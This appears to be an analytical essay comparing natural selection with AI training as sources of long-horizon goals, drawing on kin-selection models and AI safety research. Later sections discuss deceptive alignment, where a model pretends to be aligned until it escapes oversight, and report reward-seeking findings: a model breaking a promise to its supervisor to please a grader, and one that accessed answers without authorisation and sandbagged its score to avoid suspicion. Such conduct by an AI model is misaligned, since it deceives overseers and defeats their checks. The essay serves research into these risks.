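Language models have had trouble tracking calendar time. *ChronoState* (2026) cites research on agents that ignore the time between turns and so rely on stale information. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested models in four-to-six-minute negotiations. Some models were told only the total time at the start, while others also saw the time remaining at every turn. These updates should make little difference to an agent that can track time itself. The gap between tokens and seconds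 may narrow, since developers have begun to train for this skill. *AgentTime* (2026) mentions a project that rewards models for using all of a time budget measured in seconds.

A model's beliefs about its token limit can affect its behaviour even when they are wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI company Cognition had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it believed its context window was nearly full, even with ample space left. Anthropic found that summarising the conversation did not eliminate this "context anxiety", but handing the work to a fresh agent did. The later Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem. These reports do not establish that token limits in training caused it, and rushing to finish reflects planning more than goal horizon. Still, a model that misjudges how many tokens it has left could also misjudge when a goal with a token limit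 should end.

Carlsmith thinks the difference between model time and calendar time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within some stretch of calendar time. This seems right, but a goal that outlasts the episode can still have an end. If training episodes lasted an hour, an assistant that cared about results until its hundredth keystroke might go on caring for a year if its user seldom replied, but its goal would still end at that keystroke.

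Effects that occur while the model is not running are harder to classify. Suppose the assistant schedules an email for next month and then stops running. The delay before the email is sent has no length in tokens, so a goal horizon defined in tokens does not determine whether the assistant cares about the email's effects.

### Which ending favours bounded goals

A fixed, visible end followed by a reset should favour bounded goals more than death does, mainly because it can force a trade-off between now and later in every episode. A hopping robot that cared about what came after the episode would land safely instead of diving for extra distance, and training would correct it each time for the little distance it lost. Death rarely creates such a regular trade-off, because people seldom know which year will be their last, and someone who spends everything this year will probably regret it the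 next.

The advantage applies only to tasks with such a trade-off. A model that solves mathematics problems has no equivalent of the dive, so a sharper deadline would do little to shorten its goal horizon.

The effect is probably also weaker for language models than for simulated robots. A language model usually decides when to end its answer, so the answer has no fixed length. Summaries and multiple sessions let a run continue past points where it would once have ended, and the remaining limits are mostly set in tokens. The end of a run is therefore more like death, whose timing is uncertain and partly within the learner's control. But even the longest runs stop at a limit that developers chose, and benefits that come after the end do not affect the update unless it includes an estimate of them. This difference makes trained models somewhat less likely than humans to have unbounded goals,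 though the gap shrinks as developers hide, vary or delay the end of a run.

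## Consequences after death and selection through relatives

The constant-risk calculation left out everything that happens after an organism dies, including effects on its relatives. A farmer who plants walnut trees at seventy will eat few of the nuts, but her grandchildren, who carry some of her genes, may eat them for decades. If those genes made her more inclined to plant trees, and the trees help her grandchildren raise families, the inclination can spread because of events after her death.

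### Hamilton's rule over several generations

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015), in *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, write his rule as

br > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the actor and r is their relatedness. Both b and c are in units of reproductive success, such as extra surviving offspring. Relatedness is how much likelier than a random member of the population the recipient is to carry the actor's gene. It is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild, because each parent passes on half of their genes. A gene that costs a woman one child can therefore spread if it gives her grandchildren more than four extra children between them.

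Hamilton's rule counts benefits that arrive after the actor has died. Suppose a woman digs a well that gives a benefit b to one of her descendants in every generation. Weighted by relatedness, the total is b/2 + b/4 + b/8 + …, which approaches b. Her child, grandchild and great-grandchild account for 87.5 per cent of it, and the descendant ten generations on accounts for about 0.1 per cent. No generation has a weight of zero, but whether a gene for digging wells spreads depends almost entirely on the benefits in the first century or so.

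The result changes if the well benefits all her descendants. In a population of constant size, people have two surviving children on average, so she has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. Their numbers double each generation while their relatedness to her halves. If each descendant gets the full benefit b, every generation adds the same amount, b, to the total.

This can't continue for long. A well holds only so much water, and if the descendants have to share a fixed benefit b, the total falls back to b/2 + b/4 + b/8 + …. Knowledge doesn't have this limit, because using a recipe doesn't use it up. But the descendants also run out of unrelated people to marry. If their number doubles each generation, they include everyone in a village of 1,000 after about ten generations. From then on, the well helps everyone in the village equally, so it gives the gene no advantage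 over its rivals.

### Assets that stay in one place

The well in this example passes down a family, but many things that animals build stay where they are and benefit whoever lives there next. Successive generations of beavers can inherit the same dam over hundreds of years, and prairie dogs live in burrow systems that extend for kilometres. Biologists call such changes to the surroundings niche construction, and call it ecological inheritance when later generations live with the results.

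Lehmann (2008), in *The Adaptive Dynamics of Niche Constructing Traits in Spatially Subdivided Populations*, worked out when selection favours a behaviour of this kind. In his model, animals live in groups of N adults spread over a grid. Each adult breeds once and dies. The young may move to another group, and they then compete until N remain in each. If there are very many groups, a gene for altering the environment spreads when

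s + (1/N) Σₜ Σₖ sₖ,ₜ Pₖ,ₜ > 0

where t counts generations after the actor's, starting at 1, and k identifies a group by its position relative to the actor's. The terms are:

- s, the effect of the behaviour on the actor's own number of young, which is negative if the behaviour is costly;
- sₖ,ₜ, its total effect on the numbers of young produced by group k, t generations later;
- Pₖ,ₜ, the probability that a member of that later group inherited its copy of the gene from somebody in the actor's group;
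- 1/N, the probability that this ancestor was the actor and not one of its neighbours.

Pₖ,ₜ/N is therefore the chance that a beneficiary got the gene from the actor. The two sums add up the benefits over all places and all later generations, weighting each benefit by that chance.

The formula has no term for benefits to the actor's living neighbours. If the actor helps them, they produce more young, which compete with the actor's young and with each other for the same N places. In this model the extra competition exactly cancels the gain from helping relatives. Animals born later do not compete with the actor's young in this way, so selection can favour helping them even where it does not favour helping neighbours.

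In a fully mixed population, the young scatter at random over all the groups. Pₖ,ₜ is then close to zero everywhere and only s remains, so selection does not depend on the behaviour's effects on later generations. A gene that increases its carriers' immediate number of young can take over such a population even if it eventually drives the population extinct. If the young tend to stay near home, the builder's descendants are more likely to inherit the environment it altered along with the gene.

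Lehmann applied the model to animals that eat a slowly renewing resource. If the animals mix fully, selection favours eating more and more until the resource is gone. Selection can favour restraint when dispersal is limited, but only if a unit left uneaten produces more than one unit later, for example because feeding also damages regrowth. Restraint becomes harder to evolve if animals move further from their birthplace, feed over a wider area, or depend on a resource that decays quickly on its own.

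### How fast the weights fall

An earlier and simpler model gives an explicit rate. In *The evolution of trans-generational altruism* (2007), Lehmann assumed that a fraction m of the young leave their group each generation and that they may end up in any other group. An act that costs its actor C and benefits the actor's group by Bₜ after t generations can then spread if

Σₜ Bₜ(1 − m)ᵗ / N > C

with t starting at 0. A line of descendants stays in the group with probability 1 − m per generation, so the weight on future benefits shrinks by that factor each time. Relatedness to the people living in a place generally does not halve with each generation, as it does along a single family line, because the other parent is often a local who carries many of the same genes.

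Suppose an animal in a group of ten, with m = 0.1, builds a communal nest that keeps 90 per cent of its value from one generation to the next. If the nest lasted only one generation, its benefit to the group would have to be more than ten times the builder's cost for selection to favour building it. Because the nest lasts, a first-generation benefit of 1.9 times the cost is enough. This effect disappears if m is exactly zero, because the animals that benefit from the nest then compete only with each other.

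In the grid model, the young can move only a short distance, and their descendants spread outwards as in a random walk. If the groups lie along a line, the weight on benefits at the actor's own location falls roughly as 1/√t. The table compares the three cases, with the weight in the first generation after the actor set to 1.

| Generations later | One descendant per generation | 10 per cent leave for any group | Short moves along a line |
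|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00003 | 0.10 |

For an asset that never decays, the first three generations account for 87.5 per cent of the weight in the first case but only 27 per cent in the second. In the third case, the weights decline so slowly that their sum is infinite, but only if the number of groups is unlimited.

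In *Space-Time Relatedness and Hamilton's Rule for Long-Lasting Behaviors in Viscous Populations*, Lehmann (2010) wrote Hamilton's rule for finite populations as a sum over places and generations, and measured relatedness against the average for everyone alive in the generation concerned. Relatedness always falls to zero eventually, because an ancestor's descendants spread evenly over the whole population, but this can take a very long time when movement is local. If 100 groups of 20 form a ring and a tenth of the young move to a neighbouring group each generation, his formula gives a relatedness of about 0.8 between current members of a group, and about 0.6 between an animal and one living in the same group 250 generations later, which for humans is about 6,000 years.

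These figures come from a model with constant group sizes, weak selection and an otherwise unchanging environment, but human populations have grown, migrated and displaced each other. High relatedness after 250 generations also affects selection only if something the actor did still makes a difference then, and very little that people build lasts that long. Lehmann suggests that permanent farming settlements created better conditions for this kind of selection, because people moved less and left houses and fields behind them, and he asks how far it has shaped human behaviour towards future generations. But farming began only about 400 generations ago, and he points out that herding peoples live at low density and move often, which does not favour selection for conserving resources.

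The models partly support Wheaton's claim that evolution's window is not short. Selection has no fixed cut-off at the "generation or three" that his critic proposed. But three generations is a fair estimate of the window for a benefit that passes down one family line. In a well-mixed population, effects that outlast the actor do not influence selection unless they fall mainly on its descendants.

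### Grandparents and the force of selection

Hamilton also gave biologists a standard way to explain ageing. The force of selection at a given age is how much a change in survival or fertility at that age would alter an individual's fitness. It declines through adult life, because a mutation that kills people at sixty cannot reduce the number of children they had at thirty. If only a person's own births count, the force of selection reaches zero when reproduction ends, which makes it hard to explain why women often live for decades after menopause.

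*The importance of elders* (Davison and Gurven, 2022) extended the calculation to include food that adults give to others. In the model, people pool food within a sharing group, and better-fed members survive longer and have more children. The giver benefits less when members are less closely related or cooperate less reliably. The table shows what share of a person's lifetime contribution to fitness remains at ages 30 and 40.

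| | Through own births, at 30 | At 40 | Through food for others, at 30 | At 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 37% | 8% | 66% | 45% |
| Farmer-foragers | 30% | 5% | 64% | 40% |
| Chimpanzees | 20% | 4% | 20% | 7% |

At fifty, hunter-gatherers still have 24 per cent of their contribution through food ahead of them, compared with 2 per cent for chimpanzees. The chimpanzee figure is hypothetical, since chimpanzees share little food. The two species differ mainly because human foraging skills take decades to learn, so children depend on others for a long time and older adults produce a surplus.

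Davison and Gurven converted the food into an equivalent number of births to show how much this matters. If everyone in the group were as closely related as parent and child and always cooperated, the food a woman provides between fifty and eighty would be worth three to five extra children. If relatedness were 0.2, close to the values measured in the sharing groups of two forager peoples, and people cooperated half the time, the food would be worth 0.7 to 0.8 of a child, which is still a substantial selection pressure. The pressure fades with age because hunter-gatherers' food production drops steeply in their sixties, and the number of grandchildren who depend on them begins to fall at about the same time.

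People make these contributions while alive, but much of the effect on fitness comes later. A woman of 65 who feeds a five-year-old granddaughter would be 80 by the time the girl is 20 and perhaps has a first child. In societies of this kind, adults most commonly die between 65 and 75. The effects of teaching are similarly delayed. In one example from the model, ten years of instruction that doubled the speed of learning raised a group's annual growth from 1 per cent to as much as 1.12 per cent.

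People direct food to grandchildren much as Hamilton's rule predicts. Hooper and colleagues recorded food production and sharing among 1,254 Tsimane' people in eight communities in lowland Bolivia, for about 14 months on average. Grandmothers gave their grandchildren a net 117 calories a day, and grandfathers gave a net 223. Grandchildren under twelve received about 164 calories a day from their grandparents even when both parents were present, and 90 more if their mother was absent. A family's need for food strongly predicted transfers between parents and their adult children's families, but it had almost no effect on transfers between unrelated families.

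A custom of looking after relatives could produce the same pattern, so these records do not prove that genes are responsible. But together with the fitness calculations, they make it likely that selection directly favoured care for grandchildren.

### Fifty years against five months

In the LessWrong post *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, Noosphere89 (2024) argued that developers can constrain an AI much more tightly than evolution constrained humans, because evolution gave sparse feedback. A commenter doubted that the difference was so large. They took inclusive fitness to mean roughly the number of grandchildren, which covers one to three reproductive cycles, or about fifty years. That is about 120 times as long as the biggest AI training runs, which take around five months. The commenter thought AI systems' faster thinking might offset this, since five months of training could contain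 more consecutive thought than a fifty-year life.

Noosphere89 replied that the gap was far larger. Mammals usually need thousands of years of selection to develop a noticeable trait, and the best-known ways people depart from maximising fitness, such as birth control, took 10,000 to 300,000 years to appear. By those figures, evolution's timescale is tens or hundreds of thousands of times as long as a training run.

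The two sides were measuring different things. Fifty years is roughly how long an action's consequences keep having much effect on selection, whereas 10,000 years is how long selection takes to change a population. In training, the second figure corresponds to the number of updates a model needs to learn something. A chess program may need millions of games to become good, but each update depends on the result of one game. Fifty years is therefore the more relevant figure for goal horizons, although it could be too low where families stay near what their ancestors built.

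The length of a training run is only an upper limit on the incentivized episode, so five months is the wrong figure to compare with a fifty-year window. If updates depend on what happens within an hour, the fifty-year window is about 440,000 times as long as the episode. A model trained on such episodes that cared about the following year would have a horizon nearly 9,000 times as long as its episode. A person would have to care about events more than 400,000 years away to exceed a fifty-year window by the same factor. Ratios may not be the right measure, but if they are, a fairly ordinary long-term goal in a model would be as surprising as longtermism is in a human.

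### Help for descendants without concern for them

The kin models identify which effects selection can respond to, but not whether an organism cares about those effects. Lehmann suggests that his equations may apply to bacteria that release poisons. The bacteria have no goals, but a poison that remains active after the cell that made it has died can keep suppressing that cell's competitors and so help its descendants. Likewise, an urge to pile up sticks could lead a beaver to build a dam that lasts for a century, much as Singh's simulated birds found more worms when they enjoyed novelty.

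Human grandparents are different, because the help a grandchild needs depends on circumstances. A grandfather with only a fixed urge to hand over food would not give more after the child's mother moved away. Someone who cares how the child's life goes can respond to situations that no ancestor met, including by making a will. That concern extends past the grandparent's death, since the child is likely to outlive them. It need not have a time limit, and there was little selection pressure for one, because indifference to anything more than a century away would hardly have changed what people did for the children around them.

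### What could play the part of kin for a model

A trained model's closest equivalent to a relative is the same model in a later episode. Suppose an agent works on files that persist between runs. On Monday it spends an hour writing a tool that it does not need that day, and on Tuesday the tool lets it finish twice as fast. Apart from any updates in between, the agent has the same weights on both days, so the two runs have more in common than a parent and child do. Yet, as with Carlsmith's agent that could leave reward for the next day, Monday's update reflects only the lost hour. Tuesday's update reinforces using the tool but not writing it.

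A gene for making tools would spread in the same situation without anyone tracing the benefit back to Monday. The relatives who gain from the tool tend to carry the gene, so it becomes more common when they have more children. Selection can do this because a population contains rival versions of the gene whose numbers can change. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a single current policy, and a good result on Tuesday does not by itself make Monday's behaviour more common.

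If one copy of a model gives up reward to help another copy running alongside it, the second copy's higher reward reinforces the second copy's actions, not the helper's. Developers can change this by scoring the copies as a team, so that the helper's update includes the benefit.

A successor might also count as kin. It would be like a child if developers built it from the old model's weights, or more like a pupil if it learned from text the old model wrote. Training can't update the old model based on how its successor performs unless it continues long enough to include that performance. Otherwise, selection for helping a successor would have to come from the slower process Shulman described, in which developers keep some lineages of models and drop others.

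Population-based training does have competing versions, and Krueger's learners could benefit from cooperation by the learners they replaced. Context swapping moves every learner to a new environment at each step, so the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. This makes it similar to full mixing in Lehmann's model.

### Rewards for helping relatives

Developers can also add credit for relatives deliberately. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each agent an invented genotype, a short string of numbers. The similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match, so 1111 and 1110 have a similarity of 3/4. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by the h between them.

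They tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. An agent with the modified reward should cooperate when hb > c, which has the same form as Hamilton's rule. One experiment used 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. Agents could recognise each opponent but could not see its genotype, and they used Q-learning to learn how to treat each one. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b and to defect against the rest. Without the modified reward, they all defected.

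In a second experiment the agents could not tell opponents apart, so each had to treat all opponents alike. They belonged to eight communities of eight, and the members of each community had the same genotype. Agents cooperated more when the modified reward was used, when b was large compared with c, and when fewer of their links were to other communities. The last result matches the idea that limited dispersal helps cooperation because neighbours tend to be relatives.

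The measure of similarity allows cooperation in more cases than relatedness does in Hamilton's rule. Two strings picked at random from the 64 match at half their positions on average, so an agent would cooperate with a typical stranger whenever b was more than twice c. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness to a random member of the population is zero, so selection would not favour helping a stranger for any positive c.

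Both experiments set the discount factor to zero, so an agent's reward included its relatives' payoffs only from the current step. Rosseau and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, rewards that extend over time. One would give an agent 1 unit for every step at which at least one copy of its genotype was alive, plus smaller amounts for similar genotypes. An agent could then gain from its descendants' survival after its own death, as long as the training process kept counting those later steps toward its reward. This would lengthen the incentivized episode, and concern for those descendants would fall within it.

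### Which human goals remain as precedents

A grandmother's concern for her grandchildren is therefore a poor precedent for a beyond-episode goal. Selection has always responded to what happens to grandchildren, even after the grandmother's death, which looks like the end of an episode. The same is largely true of a woman who wants all her descendants to do well. Her goal is unbounded in time, as is the selection pressure that probably helped produce it, though most of that pressure comes from the first few generations.

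Ordinary episodic training does not select for concern about what happens after an episode ends, because it gives an action no credit for reward in later episodes or for reward that goes to copies and successors. This makes trained models less likely than humans to acquire goals about what happens after they stop acting. The difference shrinks if developers score copies as a team or keep counting reward across runs, although training would have directly favoured any such goals that resulted.

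Concern for the remote future may still extend beyond what selection favored. Even the slowest decline in these models gives almost no weight to the year one trillion, and people who work on behalf of that future usually do so for strangers who are no more related to them than anyone else is. Perhaps their concern began as care for children and grandchildren, and reflection then removed the limits of family and time. If so, evolution had already produced concern for what happens after death, and an AI model trained on isolated episodes would have to generalize further from what its training rewarded.

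## How each process finds and removes long-horizon goals

A model trained on isolated episodes might generalise to a long-horizon goal, depending on how training moves from one goal to another. Whether it would keep that goal depends on how well training removes it. Evolution and gradient descent differ in both respects.

As Wheaton noted, evolution tries many random variants at once, whereas gradient descent moves in local steps. Sexual reproduction also combines genes from two parents, and a change with no benefit can persist for generations by chance. The gradient varies from batch to batch, which adds some randomness, but gradient descent never jumps to a distant design to test it.

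This difference probably matters less for goal horizons than it seems. Longtermists have much the same genes as their neighbours, and they got their goals by learning and thinking rather than from a mutation. Evolution's freer search may help explain how brains capable of such thinking arose, but not why some people came to care about the distant future.

### The argument from small steps

Wheaton considers a model that doesn't share its developers' intended goal but could earn more reward by pretending to, until it escapes their oversight. Pretending is worthwhile only if the model cares more about what it could do afterwards than about what it gives up in the meantime, which requires a very long goal horizon. Slightly lengthening a short horizon would not make pretending worthwhile, and the added concern for later would compete with immediate reward. Wheaton therefore expects gradient descent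 to push against such small increases.

A calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a model must give up 1 unit of its own goal to behave well in each of the 1,000 remaining training episodes, but can gain 10,000 units afterwards if it behaves well throughout. Let γ be the weight the model gives to each episode relative to the one before. The weighted loss is (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) and the weighted gain is 10,000 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰.

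| γ | Cost of behaving well | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 0.995 | 199 | 67 |
| 0.997 | 317 | 496 |
| 0.999 | 632 | 3,677 |

Behaving well has a net benefit only once γ passes about 0.996. Below that, a longer horizon mostly reduces the net value of behaving well, because it includes more of the loss and hardly any of the gain. A process that accepts only improvements would therefore not get from the top of the table to the bottom by raising γ in small steps.

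Wheaton makes a related argument about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model becomes deceptive only if it has both a long-term goal and an understanding of its training. If x measures how long-term the goal is and y measures the understanding, the benefit of deception behaves roughly like x × y. Its slope is y with respect to x and x with respect to y. Both slopes are zero in a model that has neither trait, so the benefit of deception doesn't lead gradient descent to develop either one.

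This argument is weaker if understanding grows for other reasons, because the slope for x is then no longer zero. Knowing how AI systems work helps a model answer questions about them and interpret instructions. OpenAI observes that more capable models also appear to have more situational awareness, or knowledge of what they are and what is happening to them.

Carlsmith illustrates the small-steps problem with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It is hard to think of a tiny change to his synapse strengths that would make him a longtermist. Carlsmith suspects that more than his goal would have to change. Some accounts of scheming seem to assume that training can replace the contents of a mind's "goal slot" and the rest of the mind will smoothly switch to pursuing the new goal. Carlsmith doubts that humans work like this. If models don't either, gradient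 descent would have to change more of the model to give it a long-term goal.

Yet he does not consider the argument decisive, because people have poor intuitions about what small improvements can achieve in a space with very many dimensions. Many people, for example, have thought it obvious that eyes could not evolve. If each of n directions independently had an even chance of being an improvement, the chance that none was would be 2⁻ⁿ, which is below one in a thousand for ten directions. The directions in a real network are not independent, but there are billions of them.

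However, an improvement need not lengthen the model's horizon. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model has a curiosity drive that is limited to the episode and slightly lowers its reward. Gradient descent could extend the curiosity over all time, so that the model behaves well for strategic reasons. It could also make the model want to do the science its developers asked for, or want reward on the episode. The high-dimensional reply makes it more plausible that a path to scheming exists, but training follows the local slope, which may lead to one of the other solutions.

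Eyes evolved through intermediate forms that were each useful, such as patches of light-sensitive cells. Carlsmith describes a possible equivalent for long-term goals in gradient descent. One of a model's many drives happens to be long-term and starts to motivate good performance in training. Gradient descent then gradually gives that drive more control over the model's behaviour, because each increase raises reward. The drive's horizon doesn't have to lengthen along the way, since it is long from the start. This route avoids the obstacle in the table, but only if the long-term drive already exists.

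### What training can amplify

Selection on existing traits works in much the same way in evolution and in reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how a trait spreads through a model's outputs and found that it was the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. If each output keeps the same trait score s, the change in the trait's average level T is

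ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where ω is an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose that 10 per cent of outputs show a trait and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.02, and the trait rises to 12 per cent.

The equation allows a trait to spread even if no one rewards the trait itself. Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer, and they rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Deferring to the user had spread because it was correlated with being right. An unbounded goal could spread in the same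 way if it tended to produce well-rewarded work, although this experiment did not measure goals or their horizons.

The equation also implies that selection cannot act on a trait that no output shows, because the trait's covariance with anything is zero. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and action, where a trait absent at the start could neither rise nor fall. In evolution, mutation supplies new traits. Reinforcement learning relies much more on what a model already does at least occasionally, though an update can also change behaviour in situations the model did not encounter.

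### Human text as a starting point

Language models begin reinforcement learning with a large supply of long-term aims, because the text they have learned to predict includes wills, plans for storing nuclear waste, religious writing about eternity and essays by longtermists. A genome can't pass on such ideas, so every child has to learn them.

The starting point matters most for goals that training neither rewards nor penalises, which often include goals that extend past the episode. Suppose a long-term goal controls some share of a model's outputs, and each update multiplies the odds of its control by 1.01. It takes about 460 updates to go from 1 per cent to half of all outputs, and about 1,390 to get there from one in a million, so a start 10,000 times smaller takes only three times as long. If the goal has no effect on reward, the odds don't change, and the share that came from the text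 persists.

The arithmetic also fails for very rare drives. Soubki and colleagues sampled 128 answers per update, so a drive that appears in one output in a million would take nearly 8,000 updates, on average, to appear once. Until then, training could not directly reinforce it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses simulations to study how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, including what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

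A pre-trained model can continue a longtermist essay or a soup recipe, so its ability to describe an aim does not mean that it has that aim. Most human text is about much nearer concerns than the far future. Wheaton adds that pre-training teaches a model the ideas developers want it to act on, such as following directions and respecting ethical limits. When later training makes the model pursue goals, the easiest change may be to base its behaviour on one of these ideas. He also expects developers to start with short tasks, which would give the model time to adopt the intended goal before it acquired a long horizon.

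Text therefore makes both intended goals and long-term goals easier to learn. But it weakens the argument from small steps more, because that argument assumes gradient descent has to build a long horizon out of a short one. A model that can already reason like someone with a long-term goal may only need to do so more often.

### Goals without time limits

Wheaton treats goal horizons as starting short and having to grow. Carlsmith suggests instead that goals lack time limits by default, in which case training has to add them. He compares a model with such goals to people who give the future less weight only because it is uncertain or hard to influence, not because it matters less to them.

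The case for this default is strongest for goals that describe a state of the world. The goal "the bridge is safe", for example, contains no date. For that goal to apply only until the episode ends, a model would need to represent the ending and make the goal depend on it. Early in training, it may have no representation of episodes. In the earlier table's terms, such a model would begin with γ close to 1 for whatever goals it had, so gradient descent would not need to raise γ step by step.

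Other goals concern an action itself and end with it, like Carlsmith's example of wanting an answer to be honest. A model trained mainly on style or politeness may learn many such goals. The default kind of goal probably varies with the task, and neither writer measures how often each kind arises.

A goal with no time limit may also require little future action. A model whose goal is to solve a mathematics problem, for example, has nothing left to do once the problem is solved. Carlsmith notes that resource-hungry goals, such as maximising something over all of space and time, would lead to scheming much more reliably. So even if most learned goals had no time limit, only some would give a model a reason to seek power later.

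When two goals earn the same reward, selection between them depends on something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that one factor may be whether the model uses the reasoning a goal depends on. A schemer needs reasoning to the effect that it should behave well only while this serves its long-term goal. If the model never uses that reasoning during training, the reasoning might disappear and leave a "fitness-seeker", a model that simply wants reward or something else closely tied to being selected. Human evolution offers no obvious parallel, because hardly anyone treats reproductive success as a means to a distant goal. The argument applies to schemers but not to every unbounded goal, since a model can care about a bridge indefinitely without reasoning about when to behave well.

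A fitness-seeker's goal can be bounded and still last for months if the model regards its whole deployment as one episode. Redwood Research also describes models that care only about the reward credited to the current action. If training gives one reward at the end, as is standard for language models, such a model behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode. Training therefore may not determine whether a goal is shorter than the episode, as well as whether it is longer.

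### Reflection

Reflection can also lengthen a goal's time horizon. Someone who wants to help a hungry neighbour may ask why distance should matter and start giving to people abroad. They may then ask why it should matter when people live. Each step removes a restriction that seems arbitrary, without requiring a new desire.

As Carlsmith noted, a model can reflect on its goals without coming to care about what happens after the episode. A coding model with impulses to fix errors and pass tests might conclude that it wants to do each task well. It might instead conclude that it wants the world's software to work, a goal that extends beyond the episode.

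The argument from small steps does not directly apply here, because the goal changes during the model's reasoning rather than through parameter updates. But if reflection leads a model to neglect the episode for the sake of the future, the model loses reward, and training updates discourage that line of thought.

This correction may stop after training ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a model whose goal is reward might find that this goal makes little sense in deployment and reflect on what to pursue instead. An ambitious long-term goal could also arise by chance or because a user sets a very ambitious task. The goal could then spread to other running copies of the model through stored memories, shared context or further training.

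A long-horizon goal might need to arise only once. If each training run had a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, a million independent runs would have a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once. The goal would still have to spread, but shared, lasting memory could pass it between models, much as books pass ideas between people.

### Removal by selection and by training

Natural selection has had little time to act on explicit far-future ethics. Detailed arguments about duties to people millions of years away mostly date from the last two centuries, or about eight generations, though humans have cared about their descendants for far longer.

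Suppose 1 per cent of people are longtermists, they have 10 per cent fewer children than others, and inherited differences account for a fifth of the variation in who becomes one. Selection would then cut their share by about a fiftieth each generation. After eight generations it would still be about 0.85 per cent, and one popular book could reverse the decline. These numbers are invented, but they show why the survival of longtermism so far is weak evidence about whether selection acts against it.

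Evolution corrects goals only from one generation to the next, while gradient descent can correct a model throughout training. Developers can also test a model for long-horizon goals, for example by offering it a choice between a coin now and more coins later. Our ancestors never faced a series of choices designed to reveal whether they cared about the very distant future. Carlsmith considers these differences a reason for optimism about goals that arise before a model understands its training.

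Wheaton makes a more general version of this point. A model has a reason to pretend only if its goal would lead it to act differently from how its developers want. Some training examples must then reveal that difference, and these should correct the model's goal as long as it has not yet started to pretend. Whether they do so in time depends on how varied the examples are and how strictly training punishes small losses of reward.

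### Models that understand their training

The same tests work less well once a model knows that training can change its goals. A model that wants coins over all time may then take the immediate coin to protect that goal. A model that cares only about the episode also takes the coin, so training reinforces both equally, and the covariance between a long horizon and reinforcement in the Price equation falls to zero.

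This has only a weak parallel in human history. Natural selection would strongly favor a woman who had eight children so that they could carry on a cause for a thousand years, whatever her motive. But nobody understood natural selection until the nineteenth century, and few people have planned their families around it since. Human long-term goals mostly survived without such strategic help, so we can learn little from the human case about how much it would protect a model's goals.

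Training against visible signs of misalignment can favour longer-horizon goals. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should, in theory, use that control to give itself the maximum reward. If developers then train against that response, the model may merely learn to distrust such offers. The training might also replace its short-term goal with that of an "influence-seeker", which wants to keep shaping the AI's behaviour and will give up reward now to do so.

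Some of this understanding is already present during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a finding from Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Being aware of a grader takes less understanding than knowing that updates could change one's goals. Still, developers who want to remove beyond-episode goals before a language model understands its training may have little time.

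### Experiments on reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how far models act on what they believe a grader wants. This is hard because a model that seeks reward and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. The more the copies' behaviour differed in line with what each believed graders preferred, the more the model was seeking reward.

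Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because models can recognise a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding tests, models from later in the run tended to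 side with the grader more often, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

These results concern reward-seeking, not goal horizons. Højmark and colleagues deliberately group models that value reward for itself with models that pursue it to protect some other aim, such as future influence. A model that wants reward on this episode has a bounded goal, while one that wants influence next year has a beyond-episode goal, yet both might break the promise equally often. A model that schemes during training has to seek reward, so the trend makes one ingredient of scheming more plausible, but it also makes the bounded alternative more plausible.

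An incident the researchers cite from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos has the same ambiguity. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its reasoning clearly took into account what might happen after it answered, but the check could have been part of scoring that same task.

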